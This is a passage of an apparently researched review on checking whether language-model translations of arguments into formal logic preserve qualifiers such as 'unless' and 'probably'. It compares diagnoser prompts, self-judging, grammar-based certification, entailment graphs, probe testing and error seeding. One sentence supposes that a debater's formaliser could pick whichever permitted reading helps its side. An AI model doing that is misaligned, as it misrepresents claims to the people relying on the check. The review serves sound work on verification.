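The prompt is a more likely explanation for the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude than GPT-5.2 being blind to its own mistakes. GPT-5.2 had made all three translations, so blaming the first was neither lenient nor harsh towards its own work. The prompt told the diagnoser to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. A strict reader can nearly always find some difference between a statute and a formula, and so would never reach the later translations.

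Amrollahi and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5.2 to consider all three translations together. In its first diagnoses of the rules that had failed, it now blamed T1 for only 9% of the traffic rules, down from 84%, and 16% of the wildlife rules, down from 96%. It may have overcorrected, since it blamed T3 for most of the rest (74% of the traffic rules and 64% of the wildlife rules), whereas Claude had blamed T3 in about 40% of its diagnoses. Nobody checked by hand which translation was really at fault in GPT-5.2's round trips. (In a small check of Claude's own round trips, a human agreed with Claude's diagnosis in 7 of 11 cases.)

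The researchers repeated the diagnoses, but not the repairs, with the new prompt, so GPT-5.2 might have done as well as Claude with the better prompt throughout. They also ran the full experiment with Claude as diagnoser only once, although they repeated their main experiments twice more.

Greater agreement between the formulas does not necessarily mean they are more faithful either. When Claude replaced GPT-5.2 as diagnoser, the share of passing rules with signs of changed meaning fell from 13.7% to 12.5% for traffic rules and from 20.0% to 19.4% for wildlife rules. Both differences are tiny, and the measure leaves out most lost qualifiers, as explained earlier. Claude also blamed T3 much more often than GPT-5.2 had with the original prompt, and repairing T3 does not restore an "unless" that T1 dropped.

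### Can a model recognise its own mistakes?

A model may overlook its own errors less often than the argument so far has assumed. A formaliser has to choose predicates, arrange brackets and follow the rules of a formal language, and it may drop "unless" because it is doing many things at once. When the same model later has only to compare the formula with the sentence, it might notice the omission immediately, as people often notice their own typing errors when they reread. If most lost qualifiers are slips of this kind, s will be small even when one model does both jobs.

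The experiments by Xu and colleagues allow a rough test. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote all their formalisations and also acted as the separate judge of their faithfulness. Human annotators labelled a sample of outputs, so we can estimate how many unfaithful ones the judge missed. The table also gives the miss rates of GPT-5.4-mini, a model from another company, when it compared individual statements with the source.

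| Material | DeepSeek judging its own formalisations | GPT-5.4-mini judging individual statements |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (miniF2F) | 2% | 10% |
| Everyday sentences with explanations (e-SNLI) | 39% | 25% |
| Undergraduate mathematics (ProofNet) | 72% | 73% |

DeepSeek recognised nearly all of its own formalisation errors in competition mathematics, so a model can catch its own mistakes. In undergraduate mathematics it missed most of them, but so did the model from another company. Detection depended much more on the kind of mathematics than on whether the judge had written the formalisation.

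DeepSeek missed more than GPT-5.4-mini did on the everyday sentences, which are the closest to hedged arguments. This would fit a shared blind spot, but one judge assessed whole outputs and the other single statements. The samples were also small, with 25 problems from each benchmark. The researchers finalised DeepSeek's instructions after measuring its agreement with the annotators, which may have made its results look better. The annotators counted it as an error if a formula stated as fact what the source stated as possible, but the results don't show how often this happened or how often the judges detected it.

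In the same study, letting a model criticise and rewrite its own work made no significant difference to how often the proof assistant accepted the result on either mathematical benchmark. Acceptance measures formal validity, which may be harder for a model to judge by reading than whether a word is missing.

In rewriting experiments by Belem and colleagues, models often changed the certainty of a sentence even when told to preserve it. If inattention had been the main cause, that instruction should have prevented most of these changes. In many cases, the models probably treated the two wordings as equivalent, and a model that does this when rewriting a hedged sentence is likely to do it again when checking one.

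## How can a check be made more independent of the formaliser?

A second model helps little if it tends to miss the same qualifiers as the first. Another approach is to use a program, a fixed list or a person for some of the judgments a language model would otherwise make. All the designs below still use a model to some extent, so how independent each check is depends on which judgments the model still makes and whether it is likely to make the same mistakes on them as the formaliser.

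### Back-translation by fixed rules

A language model that turns a formula into prose may restore a qualifier that the formula lacks, as when it wrote that patients "generally" recover. Hiding the original from the back-translator stops it from copying the missing word, but it can still guess. A program that follows fixed rules can't guess. It needs a template for each logical symbol and each predicate:

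- "For all p" becomes "for every person p, without exception".
- "If A then B" becomes "if A, then B".
- Takes(p) becomes "p takes the drug".
- Recovers(p) becomes "p recovers".

The careless drug rule then comes back as "For every person p, without exception, if p takes the drug, then p recovers." This is clumsy, but nobody could mistake it for a claim about most patients. "Without exception" adds nothing to the meaning of "for all", but it is included because a human reader may be charitable too.

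Fixed rules also help with scope. A program that always writes "every" and never "any" would turn the weaker trial rule into "If every patient reacts badly, then the trial stops", which does not match the original sentence about any patient.

Controlled English is a restricted form of English in which each permitted sentence has exactly one formal meaning. If the program writes the back-translation in it, a parser can recover the formula, so the back-translation loses nothing. A formula round trip would then be pointless because it would always pass. A text round trip would be much better than before, because it would compare the original with a complete description of the formula.

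The predicates are the remaining weak point. A program that builds its templates from predicate names will turn ProbablyRecovers(p) into "p probably recovers", although the word "probably" has no effect on the solver's result. So someone other than the formaliser has to write the templates in advance. That is feasible for a fixed vocabulary, such as the nearly 200 predicates in the Texas study, but hard for a debate that could be about anything. A template for the formal library's matrix "inverse" would also need to state what the library does with matrices that have no inverse.

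A person or program still has to compare the two texts. The NLI classifier in the Texas study treated wordy back-translations as stricter than the statutes, and templates produce even wordier ones. Rule-based back-translation therefore suits short formulas and human readers best. None of the studies described so far compared rule-based back-translations of hedged arguments with a language model's, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

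### Readings derived from a grammar

Clark and Katz avoid back-translation altogether. Their system, FOL-Proof, derives its own formulas from the original sentence and compares the formaliser's formula with them:

1. A parser analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand. An ambiguous sentence may have several analyses.
2. A second program lists the possible scopes of the quantifiers and negations in each analysis.
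3. An adapter turns each resulting reading into a first-order formula by fixed rules, or marks it as unsupported.
4. A solver tests whether the formaliser's formula is equivalent to any of these.

FOL-Proof certifies the formula if it matches at least one reading. It rejects the formula only if the search was complete and no supported reading matched, and otherwise it abstains. The verdict doesn't depend on a language model, so the formaliser and the checker can't both drop "unless" because of a shared language-model bias.

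FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every altered one in all three tests with planted changes. In the same tests, the best language-model judge had missed half the changes in longer sentences. On translations written by language models, FOL-Proof matched the reference answers in 99.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

These scores apply to sentences that the grammar and adapter can handle. On ProofWriter, FOL-Proof accepted 77.8% of the correct formulas and abstained on the rest. Clark and Katz then planted their changes in "certified correct" formulas, and if FOL-Proof certified them, its perfect acceptance rate was guaranteed. The test that found 100% agreement on ProofWriter translations counted abstentions as errors, so it must have left out most of the sentences on which FOL-Proof abstains.

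Abstentions add up quickly over a whole argument. If each premise had an independent 78% chance of certification, an argument with five premises would be fully certified only 29% of the time. This is why the strict policy described earlier, which required a certificate for every premise and question, answered as few as 25.5% of the questions (on ProofWriter), although all its answers were right. A policy of using the first formula that ran, without any check, correctly answered 76.5% of the ProofWriter questions, but about 15% of its answers were wrong.

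Accepting every grammatical reading also has a drawback. All the disagreements on PrOntoQA and the longer sentences were formulas that FOL-Proof accepted and the reference did not. Some were reasonable. For example, "Some nurse checked every patient" can mean that each patient was checked by some nurse, not necessarily the same one. But the system also accepted "no A does P" as a reading of "some A does not P". By that rule, "Some patient did not recover" could become "No patient recovered", which is a much stronger claim, and Clark and Katz acknowledge that speakers would not ordinarily mean this. A debater's formaliser could pick whichever permitted reading helps its side.

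FOL-Proof also does not recognise synonyms, which matters for arguments in ordinary prose. For example, it would not certify GetsBetter(p) as a translation of "p recovers". Long sentences in such arguments can have thousands of analyses and an enormous number of possible scopes, which makes a complete search impractical.

Language models still helped build the system. Benchmarks use different conventions (one treats "the cat" as a name, another treats "cat" as a property), so Clark and Katz had a model help write an adapter profile for each, then tested the profiles on controlled examples and benchmark cases. A profile could still contain a model's misunderstanding, but people can inspect a fixed set of rules once, whereas a model judge may make a new mistake on every sentence. The greater worry is that rules adjusted to a benchmark may do worse on other text.

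There is no evidence yet that the method works for hedges. The English Resource Grammar covers a broad range of English, but the adapters cover only a small part of it, and they translate into first-order logic without equality. This logic can't express "at least two patients" because it can't state that two patients are different people. A sentence with "most" or "probably" should make the method abstain. Abstaining is better than wrongly passing the sentence, but it would leave most of Ana's argument unchecked.

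The grammar's readings can also guide repairs. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and gave a model up to three attempts to fix each one. Telling it only to try again produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases. Adding a short diagnosis raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest permitted readings raised it to 62.6%. In the last case, the model could simply copy a reading. That works if the author meant that reading, but if the rejected draft was closest to an unlikely reading, the model could copy that one.

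### Asking about the gap between two formulas

A judge that compares a whole sentence with a whole formula can easily overlook a missing clause. Acar and Goldweber instead collect several candidate formulas, use a solver to arrange them by strength in what they call an entailment graph, and ask the model only about the difference between one candidate and the next.

Take a simpler drug rule: "Everyone who takes the drug recovers within a week, unless they are immunocompromised." Suppose a model proposes three formulas:

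- A: Everyone who takes the drug recovers within a week.
- B: Everyone who takes the drug and is not immunocompromised recovers within a week.
- C: Everyone who takes the drug and is not immunocompromised recovers.

The solver finds that A entails B and B entails C. A premise should be no stronger than what its author claimed, so the search finds the strongest candidate that the author's sentence entails. It starts from C, which the sentence entails, and moves up. The step from C to B checks whether the sentence guarantees that these patients recover within a week, and it does. The step from B to A in effect checks whether the sentence guarantees this for immunocompromised patients too. It doesn't, so the search stops at B.

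The question is now only about the dropped exception, which was previously one detail in a long comparison. In general, the question is whether the original entails that if the weaker candidate is true, so is the stronger one. For a formula that someone will enforce, the search instead goes from stronger candidates to weaker ones, and the question is whether the extra situations that the weaker candidate allows would still satisfy the author's rule.

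In Acar and Goldweber's study of cloud security rules, experts judged the selected formula safe in all 20 cases. When Acar and Goldweber removed the graph and had the same model assess each candidate as a whole, the selected formula was unsafe in 25% of cases, and the model rejected every candidate in another 30%. Generating many formulas and choosing from the largest group of equivalent ones also produced an unsafe choice in 25% of cases, which suggests that agreement between repeated attempts is not reliable evidence of faithfulness.

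Twenty cases are too few to establish a low error rate. A method that failed 14% of the time would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The comparison with the model alone is also uncertain. The two methods differed in safety on five cases, all in the graph's favour, and a split this one-sided would happen about 6% of the time if neither method were better.

The researchers also examined 152 other statements. A language model flagged suspicious selections, and the researchers confirmed by hand that three were unsafe. They inspected only the flagged cases, so three is a minimum, and a shared blind spot could have hidden others. All three formulas were too weak to guarantee the intended rule. Premises need protection against the opposite error, a formula that is too strong. These three cases are little evidence of how often the upward search would produce formulas that are too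 strong.

The method also depends on the candidates, which may all lack the exception if the model that wrote them habitually drops it. Acar and Goldweber always add a formula that is true in every situation, so the search can start there. But that formula rules nothing out, so the model then has to judge whether the sentence entails the whole of A, which is the global question the graph was supposed to avoid. A simple precaution would be to generate extra candidates mechanically, by adding a condition for each exception in the original.

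To preserve hedges, the candidate formulas must be in a language that can express hedges and that a solver can handle. First-order logic has no operator for "probably", so a careful model would reject every formula that states Ana's recovery as a fact. The search would end with a premise that doesn't overstate the author's claim but is too weak to support the conclusion.

The graph can also help when a sentence is ambiguous. "The clinic opens every day except on holidays" might not specify whether the clinic opens on holidays, or it might mean that the clinic is shut then. Searching from both ends gives a formula that certainly satisfies the sentence and one that the sentence certainly entails. The two formulas differ only over situations in which the clinic opens every ordinary day and also on some holiday. Someone can then ask the author whether the clinic is shut on holidays.

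### Testing what should and should not follow

Instead of comparing formulas with the original, a checker can test their consequences. Mohammad and Sheikh call such a test statement a probe, and their method works roughly as follows:

1. A program makes an altered copy of the original statement by a fixed rule, such as deleting a condition or swapping two quantifiers.
2. A language model writes statements that follow from the original but not from the altered copy, or the reverse.
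3. A model translates these statements into the formal language.
4. A prover tests which of them follow from the formaliser's version.

If a program deletes the exception from the simpler drug rule, a useful probe is "Immunocompromised patients who take the drug recover within a week." The altered copy entails this, but a faithful formula should not. If the program deletes the time limit instead, a useful probe is "Everyone with a healthy immune system who takes the drug recovers within a week", which a faithful formula should entail.

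The program makes the altered copies because, according to Mohammad and Sheikh, language models often produced nonsense or changed several things at once. A model still writes and formalises the probes, so this method does not entirely prevent shared errors. It does have an advantage for exceptions, because a formaliser can drop the subordinate clause about immunocompromised patients when translating the original sentence. Those patients are the subject of the probe, so dropping them would leave little to translate.

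Suppose the checker expects "Ana will probably recover" to follow from the premises, but not "Ana will recover". A formaliser that drops hedges will write Recovers(ana) for both. The checker could detect this by testing whether any two probe sentences with opposite expected results have equivalent formulas. If they do, the formalisation has lost the distinction between them, regardless of the prover's result.

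The method caught 89.6% of the planted theorem errors described earlier, compared with 63.3% for a direct judge. It did particularly well on changed quantifiers (94%) and missing conditions (93%). Ordinary probes, written without the altered copies, caught 83.2%, so most of the improvement came from testing consequences rather than from using the altered copies.

This comparison is biased towards the method, because the planted errors belonged to the same four classes the probes were designed to expose. A smaller test on 384 translations by language models is therefore better evidence. It measured agreement with experts by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The probes scored 0.77 and a direct judge 0.58, while two experts scored 0.81 with each other.

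In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples, the probes missed a lost condition. The original statement is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. In other words, if only the identity maps to the identity, no two elements map to the same place. The formaliser replaced the group, whose operation can always be undone, with a monoid, whose operation may not be reversible. Every probe gave the expected result. Mohammad and Sheikh class the change as "convention drift", a difference of convention that probes cannot detect, because they say the statement does not use the extra properties of groups.

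But the monoid version is false. A counterexample is the map from pairs of non-negative whole numbers to their sums. Only (0, 0) maps to 0, yet (1, 0) and (0, 1) both map to 1. The formaliser had removed a condition that the theorem needs, and none of the probes tested a case where it mattered. Passing a finite set of probes shows only that the formula behaves correctly on those probes. The researchers warn that convention drift could contaminate formal libraries, and their separate test for it, which compares the types of objects in the statement, did flag the mismatch.

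Probes also take a lot of computation. Mohammad and Sheikh found that they needed 26 times as much as checking whether a statement compiles, while a direct judge needed only twice as much as that check. Choosing probes adaptively reduced the 26 times to 8. On the real translations, 63% of the false alarms arose because the prover could not settle a question in time. Simple premises about patients should be easier for a solver than theorems, but default rules and probabilities would need different solvers.

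### Listing the qualifiers before formalisation

A checker that sees the formula first may read the original with the formula's interpretation already in mind. To avoid this, someone can list the qualifiers in the original before any formula exists, and afterwards look for each one in the formal version. Xu and colleagues use a similar method, in which a model divides the source into claims without seeing the formalisation. A judge must then quote the formal text that corresponds to each claim, and if it can't, the claim counts as missing.

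For the argument about Ana, the list and the results for the careless version would be:

| Qualifier in the original | What it limits | In the careless version |
|---|---|---|
| "who take the drug" | Which patients the rule covers | Kept, as Takes(p) |
| "most" | How many of them recover | Changed to "for all" |
| "probably" (premise) | Certainty of recovery | Missing |
| "within a week" (premise) | Time of recovery | Missing |
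| "unless they are immunocompromised" | Which patients the rule covers | Missing |
| "probably" (conclusion) | Certainty of Ana's recovery | Missing |
| "within a week" (conclusion) | Time of Ana's recovery | Missing |

Each entry needs more than one question. The coverage check that Xu and colleagues use detects only claims that are entirely missing, so on its own it would pass "for all" as the counterpart of "most". Their instructions for judging faithfulness therefore include a separate question about quantifiers. The instructions for everyday sentences also include one about modality, and a formula fails if it presents as fact something the source presents only as possible. The instructions for mathematics have no modality question, presumably because theorems rarely need one.

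The list should include qualifiers as well as claims. Xu and colleagues print two worked examples of their claim lists, and both lose a connection. One source has the form "A if and only if B", but the list contains A and B as separate claims. The other source contains "There are women because there are two women", which becomes "There are women" in the list. A similar list for the drug rule might contain "patients take the drug" and "patients recover" but omit "unless". The model that writes the list can miss the same qualifiers as the formaliser.

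A program that searches for words such as "most", "probably", "may", "if" and "unless" can catch qualifiers that the model overlooks. It will miss qualifiers expressed in other ways, so it should supplement the model's list instead of replacing it. It will also flag some words that don't qualify the claim, but a person can dismiss those quickly.

The judge also needs a strict rule about predicate names. Xu and colleagues count a qualifier as covered if it appears in a name, so TwoCats(x) covers "two cats". By that standard, ProbablyRecovers(ana) would cover the hedge in Ana's conclusion. A check of the reasoning should instead require each qualifier to correspond to something the solver uses, or to an annotation the judge will see.

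The published results for the coverage check are discouraging, though few. Human annotators found a missing claim in only 6 of 100 drafts, and the check failed to flag four of those six. On everyday sentences, it also rejected an estimated 47.5% of the drafts that covered every claim. These rates are for claims in general and may not apply to a list of qualifiers, where each entry is a few words long and the judge is told what to look for. The inventory is easy to test directly because it needs only one model call to make the list and one short question for each entry.

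### Planting losses to measure the miss rate

Whatever the design, users still need to know how often the checker fails. One way to find out is to take formalisations that people have confirmed as faithful, remove a known qualifier from some of them, and mix the altered versions into the checker's normal work. The proportion of altered versions that the checker passes estimates its miss rate. The mixture also needs faithful versions with harmless rewording, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every missing qualifier.

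Software engineers plant known errors to estimate how many real ones remain, a method they call error seeding. Suppose a checker catches 16 of 20 planted losses and also finds 8 real ones. The estimate assumes that planted and real losses are equally easy to notice, so the checker caught 80% of the real ones as well. That would mean there were about 10 real losses, and 2 are still undetected. But if real losses are harder to notice and the checker caught only 40% of them, there were about 20, and 12 are still undetected.

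Real losses are probably harder, for several reasons:

- Planted losses start from sentences that someone formalised correctly. Those tend to be the easier sentences.
- A careless formaliser may drop "probably" from both the premise and the conclusion, so that the argument still fits together. Deleting it in only one place can make the proof fail, which gives the loss away.
- A formaliser may have removed the losses that it could recognise. What remains are the ones it considers acceptable, and a similar checker may agree.

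The lower accuracy of Clark and Katz's judges on real translations than on planted changes, discussed in the previous section, fits this pattern.

Testers can make planted losses more realistic by deleting a hedge everywhere it occurs in an argument, or by collecting losses that people have found in the formaliser's own work and reproducing them in other sentences. They should also report results for each kind of qualifier separately, because a good average could hide a complete failure on "unless". The samples need to be fairly large, because a checker that misses 10% of losses would still catch all 30 planted losses about 4% of the time.

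For hedged arguments, obtaining faithful formalisations takes the most work. Clark and Katz used a solver to confirm that each of their planted changes altered the meaning. A person would have to confirm this for changes involving "probably", unless the formal language can express probability.

### What human readers can add

A person who reads the back-translation might provide an independent check, but none of the research teams discussed here measured how often people notice a lost qualifier this way. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who graded leniently and accepted a translation that had lost a condition. Readers of hedged arguments may unintentionally do the same.

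Some errors also don't show in the back-translation, however carefully someone reads it. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* describes Monty, a system that formalises statements about computer programs. One statement was that after an insertion, the value at a given position in a list is the inserted element. A faulty formula used a form of "equals" that can crash when the inserted element is empty. A model correctly described the formula in English, writing that the element "equals the inserted element", and the comparison gave a perfect score of 1.0 because the English word "equals" fits both the faulty form and the correct one.

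Monty shows the user a specific situation in which two candidate formulas give different results, and asks which result the user intended. The same method could work for the drug rule. Given one formula with the exception and one without it, a solver can produce a patient who is immunocompromised, takes the drug and is still ill after a week. The judge then only has to decide whether the author's sentence rules this patient out. This requires no knowledge of formal logic and leaves a charitable reader little room to overlook the difference. But the method needs a second formula that kept the exception. Monty's experiments also replaced the user with a program that knew the right answers, so they don't show how well people would do.

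The judge should always see the original argument next to the formal version. "Everyone who takes the drug recovers" is a complete sentence that gives no sign of a missing clause. A judge who has both versions and the list of qualifiers can look for each qualifier in turn. Xu and colleagues used annotators to measure their checks, and these annotators worked similarly. They saw the source beside the formalisation, but not the verdicts of the automatic checks or which method had produced the output. Hiding the verdicts matters because a busy judge who sees that a formula has passed may not look closely.

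Human reading is too slow to cover every sentence, so someone has to choose which ones people read. Mohammad and Sheikh suggest sending borderline cases to experts. That saves time, but if the checker shares a blind spot with the formaliser, it will confidently pass the errors they both miss, and the experts won't see them. People therefore also need to read a random sample of the formalisations that passed. If they read 50 of these and find two lost qualifiers, the rate among everything that passed is probably around 4%, and could easily be as high as 12%. In a debate, they should start with the premises that the proof depends on, because a lost "unless" is most likely to decide the result there.
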